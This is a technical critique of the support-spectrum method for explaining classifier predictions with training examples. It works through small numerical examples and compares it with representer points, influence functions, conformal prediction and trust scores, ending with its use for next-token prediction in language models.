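Another problem with the general support set is that it relies on a single logit. Adding the same amount to every class score changes each logit but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, which is about heatmaps of important pixels, that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

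For instance, adding (−1, 0) to all three weight rows of the example gives (0, 1) for blue, (0, −1) for red and (−2, 0) for green. Every input keeps the same probabilities, but the blue score now equals the second feature, so only A, C and D score below the input. The general set shrinks from five points to three. The relative sets stay the same because the added vector cancels in W_c − W_k.

The University of Edinburgh's *Softmax regression* notes explain that, with two classes, adding one vector to both weight rows leaves the predictions unchanged, but a penalty singles out one setting of the weights. With an L2 penalty and any number of classes, the softmax weight rows must add up to zero, because each training point's representer weights add up to zero across the classes. Apart from the biases, the score for class c then equals the sum of its margins over all rivals divided by the number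 of classes. The general set therefore contains the class-c points whose average margin over the rivals is smaller than the input's.

The original rows in the example add up to (1, 0), so such training can't have produced them. Subtracting a third of that sum from each row gives (0.67, 1) for blue. The input's blue score becomes 2.33, which is (2 + 5)/3, and E's becomes 2.53, so the general set consists of A to D. The same classifier has now had general sets of five, three and four points, and only the last comes from weights that satisfy the condition behind representer values. Without a penalty, the relative sets are the safer choice.

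### Ranking a new input among old ones

A percentile rank is most informative when the input and the points it is ranked against come from the same distribution. Here they may not, because the network was fitted to the training points but not to the input. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in many settings the feature vectors of training examples collapse towards their class average, while those of test examples do not.

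If the training points of a class nearly coincide, a tiny change in the input can turn an almost empty support set into a full one. In the earlier example with twenty training points, nine of the ten blue points were at (2, 1), one misplaced point was at (2, −1), and the blue score was the second feature. An input at (2, 1.01) outranks all ten blue points. Moving it to (2, 0.99) hardly changes its probability of being blue, but its rank drops from 100% to 10% because it now outranks only the misplaced point. An input at exactly (2, 1) ties with the nine ordinary points, so its support set contains only the misplaced point, which is misclassified.

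Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach statistical guarantees to predictions, uses a very similar rank but avoids this mismatch. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon, 2025) describes a version that works class by class. To test a label, it counts the examples of that class that fit the label no better than the new input does, adds one, and divides by the number of examples in the class plus one. With the six blue points as the examples and the margin over red as the measure of fit, the result would be (3 + 1)/(6 + 1), or 57%.

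The examples in this calculation are calibration data, which the network did not train on. If their scores are exchangeable with the new input's, meaning that every ordering of the scores is equally likely, then rejecting every label with a value below 10% rejects the correct label at most 10% of the time. The size of a support set does not provide this guarantee because it is a count of training points.

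Even a meaningful support set may be too large to be a practical explanation. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so an input in the middle of its class has around 3,000 images in its support set. Agussurja and colleagues acknowledge this problem and select a few members by global and local importance.

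## Building the list by tightening a locality requirement

To choose a few members of the support set, Agussurja and colleagues maximise global importance and set a minimum for local importance.

Write g(z) for the global importance of a training point z, and ℓ(z) for its local importance to the input. For any locality threshold δ, the method solves

z_δ = the training point z with the largest g(z), subject to z being in the support set and ℓ(z) > δ

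When δ is very low, every member of the support set is eligible, and the solution z_δ is the globally most important one. As δ rises, members drop out, starting with those most weakly connected to the input. Each time the current solution drops out, the most important remaining member replaces it. The support spectrum consists of every z_δ as δ goes from minus infinity to infinity.

The main version bases both measures on representer points. Local importance is the inner product of the training point's feature vector and the input's, f_i · f. Global importance uses minus the class score, −s_c, instead of the representer weight, so a training point counts as more important the lower it scores for its own class.

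### Finding the list in one pass

The definition covers infinitely many thresholds, but the choice can change only when δ passes the local importance of some member. A single pass therefore finds the whole list:

1. Sort the members of the support set by local importance, highest first. If two are equal, put the one with the higher global importance first.
2. Go down the sorted members and keep each one whose global importance is higher than that of every member before it.
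3. Reverse the kept members, so that the list runs from global to local.

This works because the members eligible at any threshold are the ones at the top of the sorted order, and z_δ is the most important of them.

For a support set with m members and d features, the inner products take m × d multiplications and the sorting takes roughly m log m comparisons. With 3,000 MNIST digits and 512 features, this comes to 1.5 million multiplications and about 35,000 comparisons, which an ordinary laptop does in a fraction of a second. The class scores of the training points don't depend on the input, so they need to be computed only once.

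One member beats another if it is at least as high on both measures and higher on one. The members kept are exactly those that no other member beats, a set economists call a Pareto front. Suppose no member beats z. If δ is set just below z's local importance, every eligible member has at least as much local importance as z, so none can have more global importance, and z is chosen. If some member does beat z, that member stays eligible for as long as z does and has at least as much global importance, so z is never needed.

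The list depends only on how the two measures order the training points, not on the sizes of the scores. Doubling every local importance score, or taking logarithms if all are positive, leaves the list unchanged. If both measures are positive, the training point with the highest product of the two is always on the list, because any point that scored higher on both would have a higher product. A support spectrum based on exact representer weights would therefore include the top representer point of the support set, along with alternatives that a ranking by product might place far down.

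The list is usually much shorter than the support set. If the two orderings were unrelated, a support set of 3,000 members would give a list of between eight and nine entries on average (the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/3,000). The orderings are rarely unrelated, though, and the list can range from a single entry if they are identical to all 3,000 members if they are completely opposite.

### The six blue points

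The earlier classifier has weight rows (1, 1) for blue, (1, −1) for red and (−1, 0) for green. The input (2, 1) has a blue score of 3.

| Point | Feature vector | Global importance (minus the class score) | Local importance (inner product) | In the general support set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | (−0.2, 1.1) | −0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| C | (1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
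| D | (2, 0.6) | −2.6 | 4.6 | Yes |
| E | (0.5, 2.2) | −2.7 | 3.2 | Yes |
| F | (3, 1.2) | −4.2 | 7.2 | No |

Raising the threshold gives the following choices.

| Locality threshold δ | Eligible points | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | A, B, C, D, E | A |
| From 0.5 to just below 0.7 | B, C, D, E | B |
| From 0.7 to just below 2.5 | C, D, E | C |
| From 2.5 to just below 3.2 | D, E | D |
| From 3.2 to just below 4.6 | D | D |
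| 4.6 or higher | None | None |

The general list is A, B, C, D. E never appears because D scores slightly higher on global importance and clearly higher on local importance. F has the highest inner product, but its class score is higher than the input's, so it lies outside the support set.

For a list relative to red, the natural replacement for the class score is the margin over red. The support set then contains only A, C and D, with margins of −1, 1 and 1.2. From A to C to D, global importance falls and local importance rises, so all three stay in the list in that order.

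Relative to green, the list is A, B, C, E, D, which is the whole support set. In this example, the input's feature vector happens to equal the difference between the blue and green weight rows, so each point's inner product with the input equals its margin over green. This makes the two orderings exact opposites, so no point can beat another on both. The number of entries therefore depends partly on the angle between the input's feature vector and the chosen direction.

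### One starting point for each class

In the three-colour drawing, the two lists for blue inputs start with the same dot, and the MNIST lists for inputs of the same class also share their global ends. Agussurja and colleagues present this as an advantage because every explanation then includes the globally important points. They don't mention that the starting point has to be the same.

If the general support set is not empty, it contains the lowest-scoring training point of the class. That point also has the highest global importance, because global importance is minus the class score. Ties aside, it therefore comes first in the general list for every input that the network assigns to the class, unless the input's support set is empty.

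A classifier of ten digits has only ten possible starting points for general lists, and ninety for relative lists if the margin is the global measure. All of them can be identified before seeing any input. The start of a support spectrum therefore repeats across inputs even more than an influence-based ranking does, and anything specific to the input has to come from later entries. The starting points are also likely to be poor examples. In the six-point example, the starting point is A, a blue training point that the network classifies as red.

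### The support set only decides where the list stops

When the global measure is minus the class score, the support set doesn't affect which points come before the end of the list. A point is in the general support set exactly when its class score is below the input's, which means its global importance is above a certain level. A point can only be beaten by one with at least as much global importance, so any point that beats a member of the support set is also in the set. Removing everything outside the set therefore doesn't change which points inside it are beaten.

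One can build the list without the support set by using all the training points of the class and cutting the list off where the class score reaches the input's. For the input at (2, 1), the list built from all six blue points is A, B, C, D, F, and the cut removes F. With margins over red as the global measure, the list is A, C, D, F, and the cut again removes F.

Scaling the input's feature vector also changes the list's length but not its order. Doubling the vector to (4, 2) doubles every inner product without changing their order, but it raises the input's class score to 6, and the list becomes A, B, C, D, F. Shrinking it to (0.8, 0.4) lowers the score to 1.2 and leaves only A and B. With these scores, the support set amounts to a stopping rule, although Agussurja and colleagues describe support sets and the global-to-local measure as the method's two main ideas.

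### Low class scores and low probabilities

Agussurja and colleagues replace the exact representer weight, which is proportional to 1 − p, with minus the class score, on the grounds that softmax preserves order. Softmax does preserve the order of the class scores for a single input. But global importance compares scores for one class across training points, and softmax may not preserve that order because it divides each point's exponentiated scores by a different sum.

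The simplified measure and the exact weights rank E and F in opposite orders. E has a blue score of 2.7 and F has one of 4.2, so E is globally more important by the simplified measure. But the network gives E a 95% probability of being blue and F 92%, so the exact weights are proportional to 0.05 for E and 0.08 for F. F's probability is lower because its high first feature raises its red score as much as its blue score. F's blue score is only 2.4 above its red score, while E's is at least 3.2 above its score for any other class.

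Using exact weights instead of the simplified measure changes the list for an input at (2, 3), which has a blue score of 5 and all six points in its support set. The simplified measure puts all six on the list, but with exact weights, F beats E on both counts and E drops off. The list for the input at (2, 1) stays the same, because F lies outside that input's support set and D beats E anyway.

The replacement is harmless with two classes if the weight rows add up to zero, as the L2 penalty requires, and there are no biases. The class score is then half the margin, and the probability depends only on the margin. With more classes, the order can be wrong even if the weight rows add up to zero. Re-centring the rows in the example gives E a blue score of 2.53 and F a blue score of 3.2, so they remain in the wrong order.

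An exact alternative costs hardly anything. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, use the negative log-odds, which for class c is

−log(p / (1 − p)) = −s_c + log Σ_{j≠c} exp(s_j)

The first term is minus the class score, and the second depends on the scores of all the rival classes. Log-odds rise with probability, so the negative log-odds rank training points in the same order as 1 − p. The negative log-odds are −2.94 for E and −2.39 for F. Adding the same vector to every weight row can change the class score but not the negative log-odds.

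With exact weights, the support set would affect which examples are selected. For an input at (1.5, 2), with a blue score of 3.5, F ranks above E by the exact weights but falls outside the support set, so E gets onto the list only because F is excluded. Defining the support set by log-odds as well would restore the simple cut-off.

### The influence-function version needs two repairs

Agussurja and colleagues prefer representer points because they take little compute, but they also describe a version based on influence functions. This version defines a training point's local importance as its influence on the input's loss. The printed formula has the same sign as Koh and Liang's formula for the effect of giving a training point more weight, so a positive value means that more weight on the point would raise the loss. Such a point counts against the prediction. Raising δ would therefore steer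 the list towards the members of the support set that most harm the prediction.

In the earlier twenty-point example, nine blue points lie at (2, 1) and a misplaced one lies at (2, −1). For an input at (2, 1.01), the printed formula gives a local importance of −0.25 to each ordinary blue point and −0.05 to the misplaced one. The misplaced point also has the lowest class score, so it ranks above the other nine on both measures, and the list contains only this point, which the network misclassifies.

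Flipping the sign fixes this, so the list starts with the misplaced point and ends with one of the ordinary ones. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines its scores this way, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. It also measures the loss against the label the model predicted, because when the prediction is wrong, using the true label would give high scores to training points that oppose the decision.

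Correcting the sign doesn't fix the other fault, which is that the supposedly local measure favours badly fitted points. Influence on the loss includes the training point's factor 1 − p, the same factor that makes a point globally important. If the input moves from (2, 1.01) to (3, 1.01), its probabilities don't change, because the first feature has no effect on the decision. But with the corrected sign, the misplaced point now has a local importance of 0.53, compared with 0.32 for each ordinary point. It ranks first on both measures again, and the list shrinks to that one outlier.

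The split by Tsai and colleagues avoids this because it measures local importance only by similarity, adjusted by the inverse Hessian. For the input at (3, 1.01), that similarity is 22.8 for the ordinary points and 5.2 for the misplaced one, so the ordinary points return to the local end of the list.

The same split also drops the input's own confidence factor. That factor can make every influence exactly zero, as in the CIFAR-10 results of Yeh and colleagues. All local importances would then be equal, and the list would contain only the globally important examples, however well the training data supported the prediction.

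Results from language models suggest that the factor does harm in practice. Yu and colleagues show that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − p. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each answer, then tried to find those documents by multiplying gradients. In one setting with 50 documents per fact plus distractors, they recovered 1% of the right documents with the ordinary loss and 35% with the negative log-odds. When they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the latter figure rose to 100%.

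Another test of the change used an existing benchmark, deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. With the change, the drop in factual accuracy rose from 8% to 40% for an attribution method called TRAK. These tests score whole documents, in which a few confident tokens may contain the fact, so the gains may not carry over to classifiers of single images. Still, the results are a good reason to keep 1 − p out of any measure meant to be local.

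### An inner product is not closeness

The representer version has no such factor in its local importance, but its weakness is that a training point can rank high just because its feature vector is long. An inner product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The input's length is the same for every training point, so it doesn't affect the order, but the training point's length does. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026), which compares ways of matching search queries to documents, describes this case, in which dividing by the query's length still leaves the document's length in the score.

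The squared distance between the input and a training point is

‖f − f_i‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖f_i‖² − 2 f · f_i

As Koh and Liang note, the point with the largest inner product with the input is also the nearest if all the points have the same length. Otherwise it may not be. F's inner product with the input is 7.2, while the input's inner product with itself is only 5, so by this measure F is more similar to the input than the input is to itself.

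A seventh blue point, G, at (10, −8) shows how much damage this can do. It is twelve units from the input and deep in the red region. Its blue score is 2 and its red score is 18, so the network classifies it as red with near certainty. But its blue score is below 3, which puts it in the general support set, and its inner product with the input is 12. G therefore takes the local end of the list and displaces D, the nearest of the six original points.

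| Local importance measured by | List without G | List with G |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, G |
| Cosine | A, C | A, C |
| Distance, with nearer points counting as more local | A, C, D | A, C, D |

Both alternatives leave out G. Cosine similarity doesn't measure closeness either. C's feature vector is exactly half the input's, so its cosine similarity is 1 and it ranks above D, even though D is almost three times closer to the input.

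Doubling a training point's feature vector lowers its global importance if its class score is positive, and raises its local importance if its inner product with the input is positive. When both conditions hold, neither the original point nor the doubled one is higher on both measures, so both could be on the list. Part of the apparent progression from global to local may therefore be a progression from short feature vectors to long ones.

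*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), which traces behaviour learned through reinforcement learning back to individual training episodes, checks for this by also ranking the episodes by gradient size alone. If that ranking works about as well as the targeted scores, the apparent precision of the targeted scores comes from gradient size. The equivalent check here uses the length of each training point's feature vector as its local importance. For the original six points, this gives A, B, D, E, which reproduces three of the four entries without using the input's direction. The example is artificial, but the check would be easy to run on a real network.

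### Tests of different similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) give the best direct comparison of these measures in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They randomly merged the classes of each dataset into two large classes and trained networks to tell the two apart. For each correctly classified test input, they checked whether the most similar training example came from the same original class. If a network has learned to group cats and frogs as "animals", a cat should still get a cat as its explanation. The table shows how often the original classes matched when the comparison used last-layer feature vectors.

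| Data and network | Inner product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 24% | 89% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 22% | 32% | 29% |
| TREC questions, recurrent network | 40% | 75% | 76% |
| AGNews articles, recurrent network | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Vehicle measurements, small network | 27% | 68% | 64% |
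| Image segments, small network | 15% | 93% | 95% |

Inner products did worst everywhere, averaging 28% against 64% for cosine and 63% for distance, but the gap varied greatly. None of the measures did well on CIFAR-10, where guessing within the right merged class would succeed about 20% of the time. On news articles, all three were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the measure can't recover distinctions that the last layer has largely lost.

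Hanawa and colleagues also compared rankings from trained and randomly initialised networks. On the vehicle data, the inner-product rankings had a correlation of 0.85, so training had changed them little. The correlation for cosine was close to zero.

They attribute the failures to vector length. A training example with a very long vector can rank first even if its cosine is only slightly above zero. They rewrote influence functions as inner products of transformed gradients and found that, on CIFAR-10, very long vectors were rare in the training data, but only examples with such vectors ranked highest. The same few images ranked highest for test inputs of different classes.

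These results are a reason for caution about support spectrums, but they aren't conclusive evidence against them. Hanawa and colleagues ranked the whole training set, so some of the failures may have been examples from the wrong merged class, which a support set excludes. Most of the networks were also small, and they learned from about 6,000 examples or fewer, except those for CIFAR-10, which the researchers first pre-trained on the full training set. Still, G shows that the support set can include a long and badly misplaced vector, which is the weakness the tests exposed.

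The cosine of the loss gradients did best overall, finding the right original class 75% of the time on average. Bacha and George still chose it in 2025 because of these tests. For a linear classifier, it equals the cosine of the feature vectors multiplied by the cosine of the two prediction errors. Each prediction error is the list of predicted probabilities with one subtracted at the label. Dividing by the lengths therefore removes the effect of both large errors and long feature vectors. The correction to influence functions by Barshan and colleagues is also a cosine, and it raised the average from 31% to 66%. They caution that the better choice depends on the purpose, since someone looking for faulty training data may want to see the outliers.

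More recent work on language models casts doubt on cosine as a complete solution. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that the cosine between gradients depends mainly on the format of the answers, not on the content of the task, so two examples can look alike because both are multiple-choice questions. Yu and colleagues included a baseline that takes the cosine of final-layer states, and it did poorly in all their settings. But it used only the last token of each document, so it could easily miss a fact stated earlier.

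*CompassPlay* (2026) compared the inner product and cosine for a different purpose, rewarding a model for proposing useful training problems. The inner product led for much of training, but cosine finished about two points ahead on familiar tasks and three on unfamiliar ones. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of training runs.

The choice of measure can change the results considerably. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of scoring training documents across seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods agreed moderately on the scores when they used the same kind of information, such as gradients, but agreed little when they used different kinds, and how much these agreed depended on the task.

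Agussurja and colleagues leave for future work how their lists change with other global and local measures. Until someone studies this, an easy precaution is to compute each list with several local measures and rely mainly on the entries that recur. In the six-point example, only A and C are on all three lists. A starts the general list of every input classified as blue, so C is the only recurring entry specific to this input.

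## What the list says about how close an input is to other classes

Agussurja and colleagues claim that longer support spectrums "show a higher confidence in the model's prediction". For classifiers, their evidence comes from handwritten digits.

### Two handwritten fives

Agussurja and colleagues trained a network on MNIST and chose two fives written in different styles. For each five they built ten lists of training examples, a general one and one relative to each of the nine other digits. Matching lists for the two fives start with the same globally important examples. In a list relative to another digit, these examples have traits of that digit, so a list relative to 6 starts with fives that look partly like a 6. One of the two chosen fives also resembles a 6, and its list relative to 6 is short. They conclude that inputs of the same class can differ in how well the network distinguishes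 them from other classes, and that influence functions and representer points don't reveal this.

Examples at the global end of the list can be expected to have traits of the other class, whatever the input. If the margin is the global measure, nearly every list relative to 6 starts with the same training five, the one with the smallest margin over 6. That example therefore can't show how close a particular input is to a 6.

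The short list does concern the input, but the network's output probabilities already contain much the same information. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) describes a similar MNIST digit, a 6 that the network classified correctly. Its output probabilities were about 0.7 from both the average output for fives and the average for sixes, and about 1.2 from the averages for the other digits. For a clearly written 6, the network gave the right answer a probability of 99.3%. Influence functions and representer points are easy to beat here because neither is meant to measure confidence. The margin is harder to beat, and it requires no extra computation.

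A few digits can illustrate the claim about list length but can't test it. Agussurja and colleagues didn't report the network's accuracy or how often it was wrong when lists were short. They also didn't delete the listed examples and retrain the network, or ask people whether the lists helped them.

### How long a list would be by chance

Suppose a support set has m members whose global ranking is unrelated to their local ranking. In the one-pass procedure, the most local member always gets onto the list, the second has a one-in-two chance of being globally more important than the first, the third a one-in-three chance of being more important than both, and so on. The expected length is therefore

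1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m ≈ ln m + 0.58

*Smoothed Analysis of the Expected Number of Maximal Points in Two Dimensions* (Díaz and Golin, 2018) gives this result for any two independent scores. For a class of 6,000 training images, it works out as follows.

| Members of the support set | Share of the class | Expected length | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 100% | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 | 50% | 8.6 | 2.6 |
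| 600 | 10% | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 1% | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Halving the support set shortens the list by only about 0.7 entries on average, while chance typically changes its length by two or three. If one input outranks its whole class and another outranks half of it, the first has the longer list only about 57% of the time, counting a tie as half. A larger training set makes the difference harder to detect, because it stays at about 0.7 while the variance in length grows at the same logarithmic rate as the average, according to *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026). Only an input near the bottom of its class would reliably get a short list, and the 5 that resembles a 6 may be such an input.

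In a real network the two rankings are probably related, which can change these numbers a lot. Díaz and Golin report that if the pairs of scores are spread evenly over a disc, the list's expected length grows with the square root of m. Halving the support set would then remove about 29% of the entries.

With inner products, the list's length also depends on the angle between the input's feature vector and the direction that defines the support set. In the earlier list relative to green, the two pointed the same way and every member of the support set appeared on the list. This dependence could support the claim about length, because an input that points along its class's weight row has the highest class score possible for a vector of its magnitude. But a reader can't tell whether a list is long because of the angle or because of the size of the support set.

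The six blue training points from the earlier example show how this can mislead. Here are the general lists for three inputs that the network classifies as blue.

| Input | Margin over red | Margin over green | Probability of blue | Share of class in support set | General list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 5 | 88% | 83% | A, B, C, D |
| (1.2, 1.8) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 96% | 83% | A, B, C, D, E |
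| (5, 2) | 4 | 12 | 98% | 100% | A, C, D, F |

The input at (5, 2) is farther from both rival classes than the one at (1.2, 1.8), and its support set contains the whole class. Yet its list is shorter, because A now beats B on both measures and D beats E.

A list's length is also a poor guide to how much training data supports a prediction. Duplicating every training image without changing the network would double the size of each support set but leave the lists the same length, because a copy never has higher global importance than its original.

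### Ranking the input within its class

The share of the class that is in the support set, which is the input's percentile rank, is a more direct measure. It halves when the support set halves, and it doesn't depend on the local ranking. But for inputs with the same predicted class and the same rival, the share gives the same order as the margin, apart from ties. Its advantage over the margin is a common scale, which may help when typical margins differ between classes.

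Class-by-class conformal prediction uses a similar share, called a p-value. Its definition in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) has the same form as the share of a class in a support set, apart from a fraction added for ties. A p-value of 2% for the label 5 would mean that very few fives fit the label as badly as this input does.

Because the true label of a new input is unknown, conformal methods try each possible label and compare the input with examples of that class, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. For the 5 that resembles a 6, they could find that both labels are plausible. A support spectrum covers only the predicted class, so it doesn't show whether 6 is also plausible.

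The conformal guarantee limits how often the procedure rejects the correct label, but it doesn't give the probability that a prediction is right. For example, the network could classify a badly written 6 as a 5 with a larger margin over 6 than it gives many real 5s, and the wrong label would then get a high p-value.

### Why the comparison needs held-out examples

This guarantee doesn't hold for support sets, because the network has trained on the examples in them. Training raises the margins of those examples, so an ordinary new input can rank low in its class.

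Suppose the margins of training fives over class 6 average 12 with a standard deviation of 2, while those of new fives average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and both follow a normal distribution. A typical new five then outranks only 16% of the training fives. Someone who flags any input whose margin falls in the lowest 10% of the training margins would expect to flag one genuine five in ten, but would flag 43% of them.

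It's easy to check for this problem. Fermanian and colleagues note that if the comparison is valid and there are no ties, the p-values of correct labels are spread evenly over their possible values. One can therefore take a few hundred new fives and find, for each, the share of training fives with a smaller margin. If most of these shares are near zero, the training points are the wrong comparison group.

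The fix is to set aside some labelled examples of each class before training and rank new inputs against those instead. The list can still show training examples, since only the percentage needs held-out ones. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) mentions leave-one-out scoring of every example as an alternative, but uses a held-out set because leaving out one example at a time takes too much computation.

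The held-out set has to be fairly large, especially for a strict cutoff. The guarantee holds only on average over the held-out sets one might have drawn, so a particular set can do worse. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) finds that a cutoff of 1% can produce a false alarm rate above 1.5% even with 1,600 held-out examples. A class-by-class version needs that many examples for every class, which is realistic for ten digits but much harder for a thousand kinds of object.

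### Measures that use training data to judge a prediction

Jiang and colleagues tested a similar idea on real errors. Their trust score compares an input's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. Before computing it, they can discard the training examples in the sparsest parts of each class, which are often outliers. The global end of a support spectrum, by contrast, tends to consist of outliers.

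Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the classes are reasonably well separated and there is enough data, the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when the trust score is high and probably disagrees when it is low. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous inputs, so the score doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right or wrong.

They ranked test inputs by trust score and by the classifier's own confidence, then checked how many of the highest-ranked predictions were right and how many of the lowest-ranked were wrong. The trust score did better on all five small datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Its advantage shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. On the image datasets it offered little or no improvement, and they call the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, "essentially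 a negative result". Using different layers of the network made little difference.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, combined training neighbours with conformal prediction. For each candidate label, their method finds the 75 training examples nearest to the input at every layer of the network and counts those with a different label. It adds up the counts across layers and compares the total with the totals for 750 held-out images, or 850 for traffic signs. The label's p-value is the share of held-out images with a total at least as high. The method predicts the label with the highest p-value and reports that value as the prediction's "credibility". Using held-out images avoids ranking new inputs against examples the network was fitted to, although the method pools the held-out images of all classes.

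The method was about as accurate as the networks, with 99.1% against 99.2% on MNIST. Its confidence differed most from theirs on images that didn't belong to any of the classes. For pictures of letters, the digit network's highest softmax probability averaged 33%, while the method's credibility score averaged 6%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 31% and 9%. Credibility also helped find test images with wrong labels, such as a 4 labeled as a 9.

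These averages are encouraging, but they don't show which measure is better at finding errors. Credibility and softmax probability are on different scales, so a measure can have a lower average for strange images without being better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On ordinary test images, softmax probabilities appeared to match accuracy more closely than credibility did, though nearly all of them were above 80%, while credibility was spread more widely.

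Newer methods use neighbours and trust scores to produce sets of plausible labels. One method in *DANCE* (2026) searches outward from the input and records how many neighbours it examines before each label appears. It then uses held-out examples to decide how far to search, so that the set contains the correct label at a chosen rate. Such guarantees can hold on average but fail for particular kinds of input. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) addresses this weakness by using the trust score to indicate where the classifier is likely to be wrong.

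### What training data adds to the network's own confidence

The most relevant recent evidence comes from *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, in which Shin and Kim (2026) tested how well 20 scores could separate correct predictions from errors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tests covered 77 sets of corrupted or otherwise unusual images. One of several measures was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows averages for three image networks.

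| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY, which combines softmax with distance | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The trust score was one of the best scores based on feature vectors, but the plain softmax probability beat it on all three networks. The nearest-neighbour distance in the table is a later method than Papernot and McDaniel's, designed to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than errors.

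Shin and Kim also asked which information from the feature vectors is still useful once the softmax probability is known. Comparing an input with training examples of its predicted class, instead of the whole training set, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone. When they combined the distance with the softmax probability, the gain fell to about 0.2 points. They attribute this to such distances mostly measuring how well the classes are separated, which is information the last layer has already extracted.

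CANARY, the paper's own method, therefore removes the 512 directions in which the feature vectors of correctly classified training images vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input to its 100th-nearest training example of the predicted class. Combining this distance with the softmax probability matched or improved on softmax alone in 379 of 385 tests across five networks, but the average gain was less than one percentage point for each network in the table.

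*ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a simpler distance, from the input to the centre of its predicted class, which worked less well. With a ten-class image classifier, the distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for the highest softmax probability. Adding the distance to a combination of softmax probability and entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, made detection worse. This was a single run, but the result is consistent with the distance's lower AUROC.

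These results suggest that support sets will add little to error detection, because a support set depends only on class separation. It is less clear whether the length of the list will help, because it also depends on each member's inner product with the input, which involves parts of the feature vector that don't affect the margin. Those parts might contain the kind of information that helped CANARY, or they might only add noise.

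### A test for support spectrums

Researchers would need to change little in Shin and Kim's design to answer the question. For each held-out input, they would record the margin over the closest rival, the share of the class in the support set relative to that rival, and the length of the corresponding list. They would convert each measure to a percentile among correctly classified held-out inputs to put all three on the same scale. They would use half of the data to choose the weights for the margin and the list's length, and the other half to test whether the combination separates errors from correct predictions better than the margin alone. They should include the highest softmax probability as a second baseline, since it takes all the rivals into account.

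A simpler version compares pairs of inputs with the same predicted class, the same closest rival class and nearly the same margin, where the network classified one correctly and the other incorrectly. If list length helps predict correctness beyond these three factors, the correctly classified input should have the longer list in clearly more than half of the pairs.

Either version needs a control in which researchers shuffle the local importance scores among the members of each support set before building the list. Shuffling keeps the size of the support set but breaks the connection between its members and the input. If the shuffled lists predict errors as well as the real ones, the local ranking doesn't help predict errors.

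MNIST is a poor choice for this test because networks make so few mistakes on it. The MNIST network that Jiang and colleagues used classified 99.07% of the 10,000 test digits correctly. That leaves 93 errors, an average of about one for each of the ninety ways to mistake one digit for another. Their CIFAR-100 network made about 2,950 errors on a test set of the same size, which gives a realistic chance of detecting gains as small as CANARY's.

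## Applying the method to the next word of a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Agussurja and colleagues treat each choice as a classification, with the text so far as the input and every token in the vocabulary as a class. This gives about 50,000 classes for GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and about 32,000 for Open-LLaMA-7B, an open model in the style of Meta's LLaMA.

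### What counts as a training point

Text doesn't need separate labels, because the correct label at any position is the next token. For the token "RNA", a training point is any sequence in the data that ends in "RNA". Agussurja and colleagues use sequences of every length from two tokens to 20 more than the input length. With an input of 100 tokens, each occurrence of "RNA" therefore yields 119 training points, which all end at that occurrence but start at different positions. A token that appears once per 100,000 tokens in a nine-billion-token dataset would occur about 90,000 times and yield nearly 11 million training points.

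Most of these shortened sequences were not themselves training examples. During training, a model predicts each token from everything before it in its window of text, not just the last three words. The representer theorem covers only examples that contribute to the training loss, so it doesn't strictly apply to the shortened ones. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, gives some reason to think this matters little. He gave short sequences to Pythia, a family of open models, and compared its predictions with what follows those sequences in the training text. The predictions matched the training text about equally well whether he counted occurrences at the start of a window or in the middle.

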